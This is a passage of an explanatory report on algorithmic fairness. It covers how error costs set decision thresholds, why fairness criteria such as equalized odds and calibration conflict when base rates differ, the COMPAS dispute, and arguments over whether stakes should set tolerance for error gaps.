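# Matching fairness criteria to the cost of errors

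## Error rates, error costs and why the criteria conflict

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field between computer science, law and philosophy, study whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat individuals and groups fairly. Much of their work concerns classifiers, which are procedures that use data about a person to sort that person into one of two classes, such as likely or unlikely to default on a loan. Lenders use classifiers to screen applicants. Many American courts use them to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, and online platforms use similar predictions to choose what to show each user. All these systems make mistakes, often more frequently for one group than for another.

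Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical criteria for treating groups fairly. Several of the most natural ones contradict each other, so whoever runs a classifier has to choose among them and decide how large a gap between groups to allow. One common view is that the harm a mistake does should determine the choice. On that view, a film recommender may give up equal error rates to become more useful, because a bad suggestion does a viewer little harm. A bail or parole system may not, because its mistakes can deprive people of their liberty or safety. Whether this approach works depends a good deal on what the criteria measure and why they conflict.

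### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Suppose a judge must decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. The defendant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. A risk tool estimates the probability that the defendant will commit a new offence, and the court treats anyone at or above some cut-off as high risk. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the court treats the defendant as high risk and whether the defendant would commit a new offence.

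| | Would not reoffend | Would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed as safe** | true negative | false negative |
| **Flagged as a risk** | false positive | true positive |

"Positive" means only "has the predicted outcome", even when that outcome is bad, such as reoffending. A false positive is a person flagged as a risk who would not have reoffended. A false negative is a person judged safe who then reoffends. Once a court detains someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. The standard mathematics assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, and *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that real decisions often violate this assumption.

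The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. The false positive rate is the share the tool flags among people who do not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share it passes as safe among people who do. Positive predictive value, or predictive value for short, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

The false positive rate and the predictive value both depend on how many people are wrongly flagged, but the false positive rate is a share of everyone who was harmless, while the predictive value is a share of everyone who was flagged. Much of the public argument about biased risk scores is over which of those totals matters.

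### What each criterion asks for

Each of the main criteria takes one of these quantities and requires it to be the same in every group.

| Criterion | What must match across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the share of people who receive the favourable decision |
| Equal opportunity | the share who receive the favourable decision among people who merit it |
| Equalized odds | the false positive rate and the false negative rate |
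| Predictive parity | the predictive value of a flag |
| Calibration | the frequency of the outcome at each risk score |

"Error-rate parity" is a looser name for any demand that false positive rates, false negative rates or both should match.

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who would have defaulted or reoffended. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) cites this practical advantage as one reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on the criterion. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised two objections to it. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And a perfect predictor, one that refused every future defaulter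 and nobody else, would fail the test whenever default was more common in one group.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies both. Equal opportunity is the weaker criterion because it applies only to people who merit the favourable decision. In bail decisions, those are the people who would not reoffend. Releasing them at the same rate in every group means that false positive rates are equal.

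Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing for every group. If 30% of the white defendants with a score of 4 reoffend, then 30% of the Black defendants with a score of 4 should too. Without calibration, a judge who knew the figures would have a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Predictive parity applies the same requirement to a flag, which should be right equally often in each group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the flagged members of one group mostly score just above the cut-off, while those of another score near the top of the scale, a flag will be right more often in the second group.

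Calibration also tends to come without special effort. *Classification* explains that a model trained simply to predict well will usually be close to calibrated for each group, if the data let it tell the groups apart. Equal error rates seldom result from such training and usually require different risk thresholds for different groups.

Papers on crime and papers on credit can use opposite labels, so readers comparing them should check which outcome each paper calls positive. Lending papers often code "will repay" as positive, as Hardt and colleagues do, and as Bargh and colleagues do in their mortgage example. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away is then a false negative. This report treats risk as the positive class, so the same applicant is a false positive. A finding that some constraint "equalises false negatives" can therefore mean opposite things in the two literatures.

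### How costs set the cut-off

The cost of errors enters through the cut-off. Suppose a defendant has an estimated risk *r* of committing a violent crime if released. If the court detains this person, the probability that it has made a false positive is 1 − *r*, so the expected cost of detention is (1 − *r*) × cost(FP). If it releases the person, the expected cost is *r* × cost(FN). Detention has the lower expected cost, or ties, when

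*r* ≥ cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN)).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule, in which each cost is the extra harm of a wrong decision compared with the right decision in the same case. If a missed violent crime counts four times as heavily as a needless detention, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Four out of five people detained at exactly that risk would have harmed nobody. If the two errors count equally, the cut-off is 50%, and if a needless detention counts four times as heavily as a missed violent crime, it is 80%.

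So it can be rational to act as if the less likely outcome were true. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

The cost ratio, the number of false positives judged as bad as one false negative, is a value judgement, and people who study the same problem disagree widely about it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending, cites relative cost estimates for criminal justice that run from 2.6 to more than 15. The formula gives a cut-off of about 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for a ratio of 15. A defendant with an estimated risk of 15% would go free under the first cut-off but not the second, even if everyone agreed about the facts.

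Whose costs are counted also matters. A widely used German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, so the cut-off for refusing a loan is a one-in-six chance of default. Elkan criticises these figures because they measure the lost profit from a refused customer and the lost principal from a default against different baselines. Correcting this changes the bank's total but leaves the cut-off at one in six. More relevant to fairness, both figures cover only the bank's money and leave out what a refusal does to an applicant who needed the loan.

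A court or bank that applies the resulting cut-off to everyone, whatever their group, is using a single threshold. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) show that such a rule maximizes utility when there is no fairness constraint to meet. The rule determines who is flagged, but how the mistakes divide between groups depends on how common the outcome is in each.

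### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova writes the connection as an identity. With *p* for a group's base rate, PPV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from counting. Correctly flagged people make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each of them, (1 − PPV) / PPV people are wrongly flagged. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the share of harmless people, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. The derivation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so the identity holds for a neural network and for a judge's intuition.

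Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A and a fifth of group B would reoffend. The tool does equally well in both groups by two reasonable standards: 60% of its flags are correct, and it misses 40% of the people who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Missed | 200 | 80 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
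| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **10%** |

A harmless member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B. Nobody designed the tool to do this. It happens because group A has more people who reoffend, so a tool that catches the same fraction of reoffenders in both groups issues more correct flags in group A. With the same predictive value in both groups, it also issues more mistaken flags there, and these are spread over fewer harmless people.

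To equalize false positive rates at 10% while keeping predictive value at 60% in both groups, the tool would have to miss 425 of the 500 reoffenders in group A (85%), compared with 40% of those in group B. Equalizing the rates at 40% is impossible, because group B's false positive rate could not exceed about 17% at that predictive value, even if the tool caught every reoffender in the group.

The alternative is to give up equal predictive value. Suppose both groups had a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 40%, so that equalized odds held exactly. A flag would be correct 71% of the time in group A and 38% of the time in group B. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for a member of group B, which would largely defeat the purpose of using the same flag for both groups.

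Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive values may be the best of these options, at least in some cases. She also finds that, in the court data she studied, allowing the two groups' predictive values to differ by as little as five percentage points made a large range of error rates possible.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. In a group with base rate *p*, the share of people flagged is *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups but base rates are not, the shares can match only if the tool flags harmless and dangerous people at the same rate. The tool is then no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. Among applicants, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. In both groups, the bank preselects 30%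 of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. This satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the selection carries no information about who will repay.

### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

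- **Calibration within groups.** Among people in either group who get a score of, say, 0.3, a share of 0.3 has the outcome.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

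A short calculation shows why. In each group, let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of those with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, then *p* / (1 − *p*) differs too, and the equation can hold in both groups only when 1 − *y* is zero. Then *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

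Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict human behaviour perfectly. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score is certain to meet all three conditions, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between people. Better score assignments may exist in particular cases.

Requiring only approximate fairness does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Benger and Ligett measure how far a predictor departs from calibration by group and from equalized odds. They show that when group membership can be determined from the data, the best attainable combinations lie on a continuous convex curve. Because the curve is convex, a first small concession on one criterion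 improves the other by at least as much as any later concession of the same size. They also construct some limited cases, beyond the familiar exceptions, in which both criteria hold fully. Policymakers therefore have more options than "pick one", a common summary of the result.

Some scholars doubt that we can learn much about fairness from the theorem. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, object that calling a clash between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They have a point about the label, because the theorem does not show that every use of a risk score wrongs somebody. It does show that, outside the exceptional cases, a critic can always find a natural measure on which a score treats two groups differently. The same is true of a human judge who assigns probabilities without software.

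### The COMPAS dispute

The mathematics grew out of a dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk assessment tool from the company Northpointe. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The main comparison covers 7,214 pretrial defendants, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. It treats a score of 5 or more as a flag and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

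| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest. White defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been scored as low risk.

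Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion. The company based its case on predictive value, arguing that a higher-risk score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. By ProPublica's own counts, 37% of the flags on Black defendants and 41% of those on white defendants were mistaken, so the tool was slightly harsher on white defendants by Northpointe's preferred measure of error. The company called the gap in false positive rates a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. It added that such rates are of no practical use to people who work in criminal justice. That claim has some basis, since a judge sees a defendant's score but cannot know whether that defendant will reoffend.

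ProPublica replied, citing the statistician Andrew Gelman, that a system might be unbiased from the perspective of the person passing sentence and biased from that of the defendant. The reply also shows how easy it is to confuse the denominators. At one point it gives 45% and 23% as shares of the defendants with higher-risk scores, when they are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same mistake when it defines the false positive rate.

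Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right, and Chouldechova's identity explains how. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of about 1.6. The tool also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders, which adds a factor of 1.4, while its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants reduces the ratio a little. Northpointe could have removed the gap only by giving up something else. Chouldechova calculates that if the tool had matched both the false positive rate and the predictive value for white defendants, it would have missed around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

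Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped "medium" scores with "high" ones. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the company's own guide describes medium scores as drawing more interest from supervision agencies, and that the disparity grows when only "high" scores count. With that cutoff, 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants who did not reoffend were flagged. Barenstein found, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), that an error in constructing the dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's headline comparison still holds.

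Differences in criminal record explain part, but not all, of the gap in false positives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova finds that the odds of a high-risk score are 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusts for age, sex, number of prior offences and charge severity, the odds are still 1.7 times as high.

Every figure on both sides relies on arrest data, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of an offence. In the national statistics that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend without being caught. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured base rates are inaccurate, and so are the error rates, predictive values and calibration curves that depend on them.

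How much a gap in error rates harms people depends on what a court does with a high-risk flag. Chouldechova models a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get a longer penalty and everyone else gets a shorter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. The gap in Broward County was about 21 percentage points. If a flag added a year in custody, Black defendants who do not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in custody, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend. If it added a week, the difference would be about a day and a half. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. A high score may then count as a benefit, in which case the same gap would favour the group with more false positives.

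## The case for letting the stakes decide

Many people would accept the Broward County gap in false positive rates if a flag added a week in custody, but not if it added a year. In *Getting Fairness Right*, Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki (2020) offer developers of classifiers a rule based on a similar distinction. For high-risk applications such as bail and parole, they write, the goal is to keep both error rates equal across groups. For low-risk ones such as film recommendation, developers could accept "a manageable degree of extra risk" in exchange for more utility.

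Ruf and colleagues give the rule one short paragraph and do not say how much extra risk is manageable. The case for it starts from the fact that unequal error rates place more of the burden of a system's mistakes on harmless people in one group than in another. If the mistake is recommending a dull film, sharing that burden evenly does little good, and viewers may reasonably prefer a service that works better overall. But if the mistake is a month in jail, innocent people lose their liberty for the sake of public safety, and one group loses more of it than the other. A court therefore needs a much stronger justification for unequal error rates than a film service does.

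### What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes depend on the size of the harm, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it, whether the person subject to the decision could have avoided it, and whether the state is using force. The table shows where an error against that person falls on each dimension.

| | Film recommendation | Credit | Bail | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of harm** | a wasted evening | a dearer loan, or a home or business the applicant cannot buy | days to months in jail | months or years more in prison |
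| **Reversibility** | immediate | partial, if another lender says yes | release ends the harm but cannot return the time | a later hearing can end the harm but cannot return the time |
| **Who bears it** | the viewer, who also gets the good suggestions | the applicant, while the lender keeps the gains | the defendant, while the public gets the safety | the prisoner, while the public gets the safety |
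| **Opting out** | easy | possible only by going without or finding another lender | impossible | impossible |
| **State coercion** | none | none | yes, against someone awaiting trial | yes, against someone serving a sentence |

The European Union's AI Act uses similar dimensions to judge how risky a system is. Article 7, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the intensity of the harm, how many people it could reach, and whether they can reasonably opt out. It also covers imbalances of power and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

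Decisions can rank differently on different dimensions. Wrongly denying parole usually takes more time from a person than wrongly denying bail, but the parole applicant has a conviction and the bail defendant may never be convicted. Anyone who wants a single ranking of stakes has to decide how much that difference matters. The table also leaves out false negatives, which mostly harm people other than the one being assessed. A lender loses its money, and a victim of violent crime may suffer harm as grave and permanent as any done to the defendant.

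The stakes are hardest to judge in credit, because the harm of a refusal depends on what other lenders do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Creel and Hellman that an arbitrary mistake becomes a moral concern when it shuts someone out of an important opportunity altogether. That could happen if every lender bought the same scoring tool, or different tools trained on the same faulty data. Each lender might then consider its own refusals minor, even though the applicant could not borrow from any of them.

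Institutions can also change the stakes. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that reformers should spend less effort choosing between fairness metrics and more on reducing the inequalities that feed into decisions and the harm to people whom the decisions go against. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, give an example of changing the stakes in a mathematical model where people respond to incentives. The institution first equalises error rates by randomly altering some of the classifier's outputs. It then adjusts the penalty or reward for each group until the same share of each group complies with the rules. Because base rates are then equal, predictive values match as well, and the conflict between the criteria disappears. The drawback is that the same classification may bring a harsher consequence in one group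 than in the other. A court that treats its penalties as fixed and decides only how large an error gap to allow overlooks the choice of penalties, which may matter more.

### Which error to equalise

In most decisions, only one kind of error hurts the person the decision is about. Needless detention hurts a defendant, for example, but mistaken release does not. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes a toolkit for auditing classifiers, uses this to choose which errors to compare across groups. If the intervention is punitive, the auditor compares false positives, because these are the people it hurts needlessly. If it is assistive, the auditor compares false negatives, because missing people who need help may hurt them, while giving unneeded help does not. *Aequitas* counts pretrial release decisions as punitive. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to classification by large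 language models.

For both a support programme and a lender, the error to equalise is the wrongful refusal, which leaves a person without a benefit they should have had. This error is a false negative for the programme, which helps the people it flags, but a false positive for the lender, which turns away the people it flags.

A prediction of reoffending can be used to punish people or to help them. *Case Study* (2020) describes a programme that offers social services to people predicted to be at risk of further misdemeanours. The programme is so small that it misses almost everyone who will reoffend, which makes false negative rates hard to compare. Suppose it reaches 2% of future reoffenders in one group and 1% in another. The false negative rates, 98% and 99%, look nearly equal, but future reoffenders in the first group are twice as likely to get help. *Case Study* therefore favours comparing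 the share of future reoffenders that the programme reaches in each group.

Help can also do harm. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that the harm of unneeded support depends on how welcome and how restrictive it is, and that such support may waste places in a program. Compulsory treatment would be a difficult case, since recipients may experience it as punishment even if the agency calls it help.

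People who agree that a decision is punitive may still disagree about which measure of false positives to use. *Aequitas* recommends both the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) repeats the rule that high-risk applications, such as face recognition, should have equal error rates. But it also advises that punitive decisions generally call for equal predictive value. Bail is both high-risk and punitive, so the two recommendations support opposite sides of the COMPAS dispute.

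### What the balance of errors says about people's interests

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) gives a reason to favor error-rate criteria, starting from a distinction between belief and action. Equal predictive value means a judge can believe a score to the same degree whatever the defendant's race. But Hellman thinks fairness is mainly about how institutions treat people, which depends on how they balance false positives against false negatives.

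Her examples are airport screening and criminal trials. Airport staff search people on slight suspicion because a needless search is an inconvenience, while a missed terrorist may kill. Courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to convict. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In each case, the balance between the two kinds of error reflects how heavily the institution weighs the interests of the people it might wrong.

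If juries could convict Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, but white defendants only beyond reasonable doubt, everyone would recognise that as discrimination. Hellman argues that a standard of proof and a ratio of errors express the same rule, so applying different ratios to different races is discrimination too. COMPAS seems to do this. By ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.6 times their false negative rate, while for white defendants it was about half their false negative rate.

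Hellman then explains why the appearance is misleading. Suppose a court detains anyone with a risk of at least 50%, and everyone's true risk is either 60% or 20%. The court knows these risks and applies the same cut-off to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At 60% risk, detained | 500 | 200 |
| At 20% risk, released | 500 | 800 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| False negatives | 100 | 160 |
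| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

Group A has two false positives for every false negative, and group B has one false positive for every two false negatives. Yet the court weighs the two errors the same way for everyone. The ratios differ only because a larger share of group A is at high risk.

Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness itself. It gives the institution a reason to check whether its data are biased, and she says that such checks deserve special effort when mistakes would have serious consequences. It is also a reason to ask where the difference in base rates comes from. Her example is a parole board that finds, correctly, that prisoners who suffered abuse as children reoffend more often. If the board keeps them in prison for that reason, it adds to the harm of a wrong that someone else did to them,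 which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

This supports part of the view that stakes should decide. The duty to investigate a gap grows with the harm the gap causes. Whether the institution must then close the gap is a separate question, and Hellman herself concludes that American law forbids the usual method, setting different risk cut-offs for different races.

### Who pays for poor prediction

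A second argument for equal error rates concerns incentives. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of bad predictions from the group that suffers them to the decision-maker. Suppose a lender can catch 80% of future defaulters in a large group while refusing 10% of its good borrowers. In a smaller group with thin credit files, catching 80% means refusing 30% of the good borrowers. Without a constraint, good borrowers in the smaller group are refused more often because the lender has less information about them. Equalized odds would require the lender to refuse 30% of good borrowers in both groups, or to catch fewer defaulters in both. Hardt and colleagues show that, whatever share of good borrowers the lender refuses, it can catch only the share of defaulters that it could catch in the group it predicts worse at that rate. The lender now loses good customers in its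 main market, so it has a reason to gather better data on the smaller group.

The lender can, however, comply by treating the large group worse, which harms good borrowers in that group until the data improve. The incentive also works only if the decision-maker bears the loss. A bank earns less when it turns away good customers, but a court loses no revenue when it detains harmless people, and most of the harm falls on defendants and the public. The argument is therefore stronger for credit than for bail, although the stakes in bail are higher.

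### A tolerance that shrinks as the stakes rise

Exact equality is rarely practical, so developers usually fix a tolerance, the largest gap they will allow. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, train classifiers to be as accurate as possible while the gap between any two groups stays at or below a chosen limit, ε. The view that stakes should decide makes this limit depend on the stakes, *s*:

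maximise *U*(*d*) subject to Δ(*d*) ≤ ε(*s*), where ε(*s*) falls as *s* rises.

Here *d* is the decision rule, *U* is its utility, Δ is the largest gap between groups in the error that matters, and ε is the limit on that gap. A film service might have an ε of 100 percentage points, which is no constraint, while a parole board might have one of two or three points.

For loans and hiring, Günlük and Lawless would apply the limit only to wrongful refusals, because they think these harm society much more than wrongful approvals. They add that equalized odds may be too strict where the two errors do about the same harm. This is surprising, since equal harm seems like a reason to watch both errors. Perhaps they mean that if one group suffers more of one error and another group suffers more of the other, the harms can cancel out. But this works only if the same people bear both errors, which isn't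 the case in bail.

Many audits use one fixed tolerance for everything. *Aequitas* sets it at 0.8 in a worked example, so two groups' error rates are too far apart if the lower is less than 80% of the higher. This matches the "four-fifths rule" that practitioners borrow from American employment law. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* calls that rule crude. It is not a legal test for discrimination, and it often catches harmless practices and misses suspicious ones. Applied to false positive rates, a limit of 0.8 would fail a system with rates of 1% and 2% but pass one with rates of 40% and 49%, even though the gap is one in every hundred harmless people in the first system and nine in the second. A tolerance tied to stakes would at least take account of what happens to those people.

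Recommenders and courts may need different criteria, though, rather than the same criterion at different strengths. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, define unfairness as wrongful discrimination and compare a recommender with a judge. In the recommender case, scores that mean different things for different groups leave one group worse off, so fairness requires calibration between groups. In the judge case, the scores also lack calibration, but error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. If they are right, the recommender's duty differs from the judge's and might be strict.

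### What happens when both sides scale

The formula assumes that the tolerance should shrink as stakes rise. This is not obvious, because closing the gap also does more harm when the stakes are higher. A longer detention does more harm to each person detained needlessly, but it also prevents more crime when the court detains the right person. The public therefore loses more if a fairness constraint makes the court release that person.

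Suppose an unconstrained system has a gap of 20 percentage points, and each point does 16 units of harm. Closing the gap by *x* points reduces utility by *x*² units, so each additional point closed reduces utility by more than the one before.

| Gap left | Utility lost | Harm of the gap | Total cost | Total if both are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 320 | 320 | 32,000 |
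| **12 points** | 64 | 192 | **256** | **25,600** |
| 4 points | 256 | 64 | 320 | 32,000 |
| 0 points | 400 | 0 | 400 | 40,000 |

The best gap is 12 points at low stakes, and it is still 12 points when the lost utility and the harm are both a hundred times as large. In general, if *L*(*g*) is the utility lost by holding the gap to *g* and *H*(*g*) is the harm of that gap, the total loss at stakes *s* is *s* × (*L*(*g*) + *H*(*g*)). Changing *s* multiplies the total for every gap by the same factor, so the best gap stays the same. Multiplying both error costs by a hundred also leaves Elkan's cut-off unchanged.

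The result also applies when the stakes are low. An unequal film recommender does little harm, but low stakes alone do not justify the inequality, because making the recommender equal would also sacrifice little enjoyment per viewer.

The tolerance shrinks only if the harm of the gap grows faster than the utility at risk. If utility in the example grows 100-fold and the harm of the gap grows 200-fold, the best gap falls from 12 points to 4. If the harm grows 250-fold, the best gap falls to zero. So anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think that the harm of unfairness grows faster than utility as decisions become more serious.

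Administrative costs offer a modest argument for letting the stakes decide. Collecting data on group membership and measuring error rates may cost about the same for a film service as for a court, and when the stakes are tiny, that cost could outweigh the whole benefit of fairness. This would justify leaving trivial systems unchecked, but not setting different tolerances for credit and parole.

### Why unfairness might grow faster than utility

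Jailing people for something they would not have done violates their rights, while giving them bad film suggestions does not. If rights limit what a state may do for the general good, a court cannot just weigh the harm of a gap against the crime prevented, and the scaling argument fails at its first step. Hellman cites a version of this idea from Di Bello and O'Neil, who argue that equal protection requires everyone to face the same risk of mistaken conviction. Hellman herself is concerned only with gaps between protected groups.

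However, a right against wrongful detention protects people from the error itself, and equalising error rates can produce more errors. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the tool had false positive rates of 40% in group A and 10% in group B, and flagged 280 harmless people. Setting both rates at 25%, while catching the same share of reoffenders, would flag 325, with 75 fewer in group A and 120 more in group B. A defender of equal rates has to argue that people have a separate right to equal risk, strong enough to outweigh the extra mistakes.

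That right is hard to state. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), which discusses false convictions, describes equal error rates as an intuitive criterion with many counterexamples. In a pair of scenarios from Beigang, error rates differ between religious groups in opposite directions, so the criterion would imply that the trial system is biased against both Muslims and Christians. Potential victims of crime also have a claim to protection, so an appeal to rights does not support only the defendant's side.

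People can often repair small errors themselves. A viewer skips the film, and a refused applicant may try another bank. This reduces the harm of a gap but not the drawbacks of closing it, which supports letting the stakes decide. A defendant cannot get back a month spent in jail, and if he loses his job or home, the harm may continue long after his release.

But irreversibility is mainly a reason to make fewer permanent mistakes, whichever group they affect. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) considers software that predicts whether a patient would want a do-not-resuscitate order. If it wrongly predicts that the patient would, doctors may withhold treatment that could have saved a life. If it wrongly predicts that the patient would not, clinicians or relatives can still review the decision. The paper concludes that balancing error rates may not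 be enough and proposes penalising the fatal error more heavily. That penalty changes the cut-off for everybody but does not determine how large a gap between groups is acceptable. In bail decisions, some false negatives are also fatal, because a defendant who was wrongly judged safe to release kills someone.

The scaling argument depends on adding up harms and benefits as if one person received them all. That is roughly true of a viewer, who puts up with some bad suggestions to get the good ones. But a harmless defendant in jail gets almost nothing from the safety his detention is supposed to provide. It seems wrong to offset his loss with small gains to many other people, and the greater his loss, the more wrong it seems.

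The legal scholar Aziz Huq, to whom Hellman replies, would count the benefits of detention to other members of the defendant's group. According to official figures that Hellman cites, 51% of violent victimisations in the United States from 2012 to 2015 occurred within racial groups, so detention could protect the same minority that bears more of the false positives. Hellman answers with the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Unprepared men who never sat the exam may benefit, because they face less competition for jobs, but few people would say that this makes the exam fair to the men who took it. She accepts that such benefits matter morally, but denies that they cancel the unfairness.

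This reason answers the scaling argument more directly than the other two, but it depends more on who bears the harm than on how large the harm is. A patient who takes a screening test risks both kinds of error but also benefits from the test, whereas an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses gets no share of the bank's profit. On this reasoning alone, the bank should have the smaller tolerance, even if the loan is modest and the disease is deadly.

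## The case for one risk threshold when stakes are high

Suppose two defendants from different groups each have a 15% risk of committing a violent crime if released, and the court jails one and frees the other to keep false positive rates equal across the groups. The jailed defendant could reasonably object that he faces a stricter standard than an equally risky person, and his objection is stronger if he is held for a year than for a night. On this view, the more harm a wrong decision does, the stronger the reason to hold everyone to the same risk standard, even if groups end up with different error rates.

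The view also avoids the scaling problem, because its defenders deny that the gap is a harm in itself. If they are right, *H*(*g*) is zero for every gap, so closing one brings a loss and no gain, and the loss grows with the stakes.

### Why the best rule has one cut-off

Corbett-Davies and colleagues base their case on a simple model of bail. Let *Y* be 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 for anyone else. Let *d*(*X*) be the probability that the court detains a person with visible characteristics *X*. Each detention costs *c*, measured in violent crimes prevented, so if *c* is 0.2, preventing one crime is worth exactly five detentions. The utility of a decision rule is

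*u* = E[*Y* × *d*(*X*)] − *c* × E[*d*(*X*)],

where E means the average over all defendants. The first term stands for the crimes prevented and the second for the cost of the detentions.

The court cannot observe *Y*. At best it knows *p*, the probability that *Y* is 1 for someone with those characteristics. Putting *p* in place of *Y* and collecting terms gives

*u* = E[*d*(*X*)(*p* − *c*)].

Each defendant now contributes a separate amount to the total. If *c* is 0.2, detaining someone with a 35% risk adds 0.15, and detaining someone with a 10% risk subtracts 0.10. The court therefore maximizes the total by detaining everyone whose *p* is above *c* and releasing everyone whose *p* is below it. Changing any of these decisions would lower that defendant's contribution without raising anyone else's. A defendant's group may help to predict *p*, but once the court knows *p*, the group is not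 in the formula.

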